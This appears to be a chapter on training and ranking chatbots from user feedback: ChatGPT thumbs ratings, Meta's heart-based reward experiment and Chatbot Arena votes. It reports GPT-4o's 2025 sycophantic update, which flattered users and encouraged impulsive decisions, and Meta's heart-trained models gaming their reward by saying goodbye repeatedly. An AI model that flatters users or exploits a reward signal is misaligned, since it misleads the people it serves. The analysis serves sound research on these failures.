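Paid contractors supplied most of the comparisons used to train the first RLHF systems. Once chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, developers could also learn from people asking questions for their own purposes, as Joachims had learned from people using search engines. The nearest equivalents of clicks are the thumbs and hearts users give single answers and the votes they cast between two answers. Developers have used all three to train or rank models, and have run into some of the same problems search researchers had with clicks.

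### The thumbs-up reward in ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic and flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. That Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of the update. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

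Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.64. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.66. Several small changes could therefore each be harmless alone but together make the flattering answer score higher, which fits OpenAI's report that each change looked beneficial on its own. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published neither the real weights nor a test of the update without the thumbs signal.

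Before the release, OpenAI ran a small live test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage, and the results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. The live test relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in that feedback. More comparisons might not have helped, since people who enjoy flattery may also choose the more flattering of two answers.

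OpenAI said it would treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good. It also planned specific tests for sycophancy and an optional early-testing phase for users. A few days earlier, in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful. Like most company announcements, neither statement cites any research.

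### Hearts at Meta

Meta published a more controlled test of a similar idea in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. A ten-point increase in the percentage of hearts on a person's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

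They collected a million answers, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which ones did. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. They also applied it to ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts during live tests.

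Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three learned from a reward model for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and a separate one for safety, weighted 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
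| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts for the third version is convincing. The 9.7% rise for the second is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, though one person can send many. Han and colleagues describe the third version's loss of helpfulness as 16%, but this percentage means little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

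Goodbyes became more common because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot learned to exploit it. One version trained on hearts answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The third version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

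Joachims had avoided a similar problem by comparing pages only within a query. Comparing two answers at the same point in a conversation would also be fair, because both would benefit equally from a user who was about to leave. Hearts come from unrelated conversations, so Han and colleagues tested how much the lack of pairs hurts accuracy. They randomly kept one answer from each pair in a public Anthropic dataset and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs.

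This result probably understates the problem with hearts. Randomly choosing which answer to keep made good and bad labels equally likely at every point in a conversation, whereas real hearts cluster around goodbyes and emotional topics. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. To limit the side effects, the researchers relied on the other two reward models and a low weight for hearts. They suggested that a later version could reward hearts only when an answer also scored well on helpfulness.

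### Votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website that university researchers opened in 2023, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four buttons as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Only the last gives any information about the answers' absolute quality.

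Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, say they chose comparisons because so many different people could not share a consistent grading standard. By January 2024, they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Graduate students who carefully checked a sample of the answers agreed with the users 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

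Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model and divides each vote's weight by the chance that the site would pick that pair. If the site picks one pair 4% of the time and another 1%, a vote on the second counts four times as much. Without this correction, the scores could depend on which pairs the site shows most often, as in the earlier cycle where extra comparisons between A and C put C on top. Joachims and colleagues used the same inverse weighting for clicks, but a search engine has to estimate how likely users are to look at each result. Arena knows the chances exactly because it sets them.

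Chiang and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing pairs, which favors those where one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty about the winning chance. With equal variance, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 400. In a simulation based on real votes, estimating the winning chances to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random choice. For the models' overall scores, the saving was much smaller, at 16,400 votes against 17,200.

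RUCB gradually stops showing bad options, but Arena's proposed rule does not, because a leaderboard has to rank weak models as well as find the best one. Chiang and colleagues cite Liu's survey of learning to rank and a 2015 paper on dueling bandits by Balázs Szörényi and colleagues, including Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier. They do not cite Joachims, Yue or interleaving, although each Arena voter compares two systems, as a searcher does on an interleaved page.

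### The dispute over Arena's rankings

Developers soon used Arena's leaderboard to advertise their models, which gave them a reason to aim for a high rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million votes on 243 models. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" objected mainly that developers could enter many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only one score. Meta entered 27 such versions before it released Llama 4, by the paper's count. Every score is partly luck, so the highest of many scores tends to be too high. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical models, each with a 95% margin of error of 20 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high, enough to suggest that the model would win 53% of votes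 against an equally good one.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who keeps only the best score benefits from this noise.

The size of the benefit is less clear. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested gains of 50 points or more, but Arena objected that these depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the models varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. Arena also argued that part of any gain is real, because testing different versions helps a developer find a better model. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this practice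 still encourages companies to game the ranking and hides the scores of their rejected models.

In a separate case, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was customized to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version. Its current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions privately. But if a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

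The other main dispute was about how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that one model from Google or OpenAI could take part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the smaller developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Regret in dueling bandits measures this same concern, although Arena does not present it that way. Inverse weighting can keep uneven sampling from biasing the scores, but models that appear less often still have wider margins of error, and their developers get less data.

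When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from Arena prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the first test. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt to the kinds of questions Arena users ask, but not how far it would rise on the leaderboard.

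Models also disappear from the site, and inverse weighting cannot correct for this. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing. The share of non-English prompts rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a retired model's score reflects an older mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of prompts, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four.

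Singh and colleagues cite neither Joachims nor the main papers on interleaving and dueling bandits. Arena has since used its votes to train models as well as rank them. In an October 2026 post, it reported training image models on five million votes together with rewards based on written criteria. One of these models, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's image leaderboard. The ranking used new votes, but they came from the same site as the training data, so the result is weaker evidence about what other people would prefer.

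### What carries over from clicks

The four kinds of feedback differ in who responds and what those people have seen:

| | Who responds | What they see | What the response records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search clicks | People looking for a page to read | Short summaries in a ranked list | A choice, often after skipping other results |
| ChatGPT thumbs | Users who decide to rate an answer | Usually one answer | A good or bad mark |
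| Meta hearts | Users who react, on about 0.1% of messages | Usually one answer | A good mark |
| Arena votes | Visitors, probably many of them hobbyists and researchers | Two full answers from anonymous models | A comparison, a tie, or two bad answers |

Searchers click to reach a page, so they produce clicks without extra effort, whereas leaving a heart is optional and its absence reveals little. Joachims ignored unclicked results below the last click, but Meta trained its reward model using every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most users probably never considered leaving one.

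The search model from 2016 suggests a way to describe this:

P(heart) = P(the user reacts at all) × P(the user likes the answer)

Suppose people leave hearts on 1% of the companionship answers they like but only 0.1% of the programming answers they like. If each group receives 100,000 answers and likes half of them, companionship gets 500 hearts and programming gets 50. Weighting each heart by the inverse of its group's rate would make the two totals equal, but that rate is hard to measure. A search engine can move a page to another position to see how position affects clicks, but a chatbot developer cannot assign people to leave hearts more or less often. Han and colleagues did not attempt this correction. They credit recommender systems as an inspiration for learning from users' behavior, but cite neither Joachims nor research on interleaving or dueling bandits.

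Correcting for position carries over more easily to Arena. In March 2026, the site began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, as well as models from the same developer as the earlier part of the chat. From May, Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. For position, the formula has this form:

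P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + *c*)))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of the left and right models, and *c* is the advantage of being on the left. If *c* is 0.2, the left answer wins 55% of the time when the models are equally good. Like the two-tower model for clicks, this method needs data in which the same item appears in different positions. Arena can get such data by randomly assigning models to sides. The resemblance is weak evidence that the method was borrowed from work on clicks, because statisticians correct for home advantage in sports the same way.

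In June 2026, Arena also introduced a leaderboard that does not rely on side-by-side votes. It ranks AI agents, which do longer tasks such as writing software, using signals such as file downloads, repeated requests and expressions of disapproval. Arena explains that each user works with a single agent, sometimes for hundreds of turns. This method is closer to learning from clicks, but behavior is hard to interpret without a direct comparison, as Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims found in their 2008 search experiment.

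Arena has far more data than they did, but more data does not fix a flawed measure. One of its original scores recorded how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. An agent that makes 20 mistakes and fixes 15 would score 75%, while one that makes two and fixes one would score 50%. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to include every turn it could judge, so that agents also get credit for work that needs no correction.
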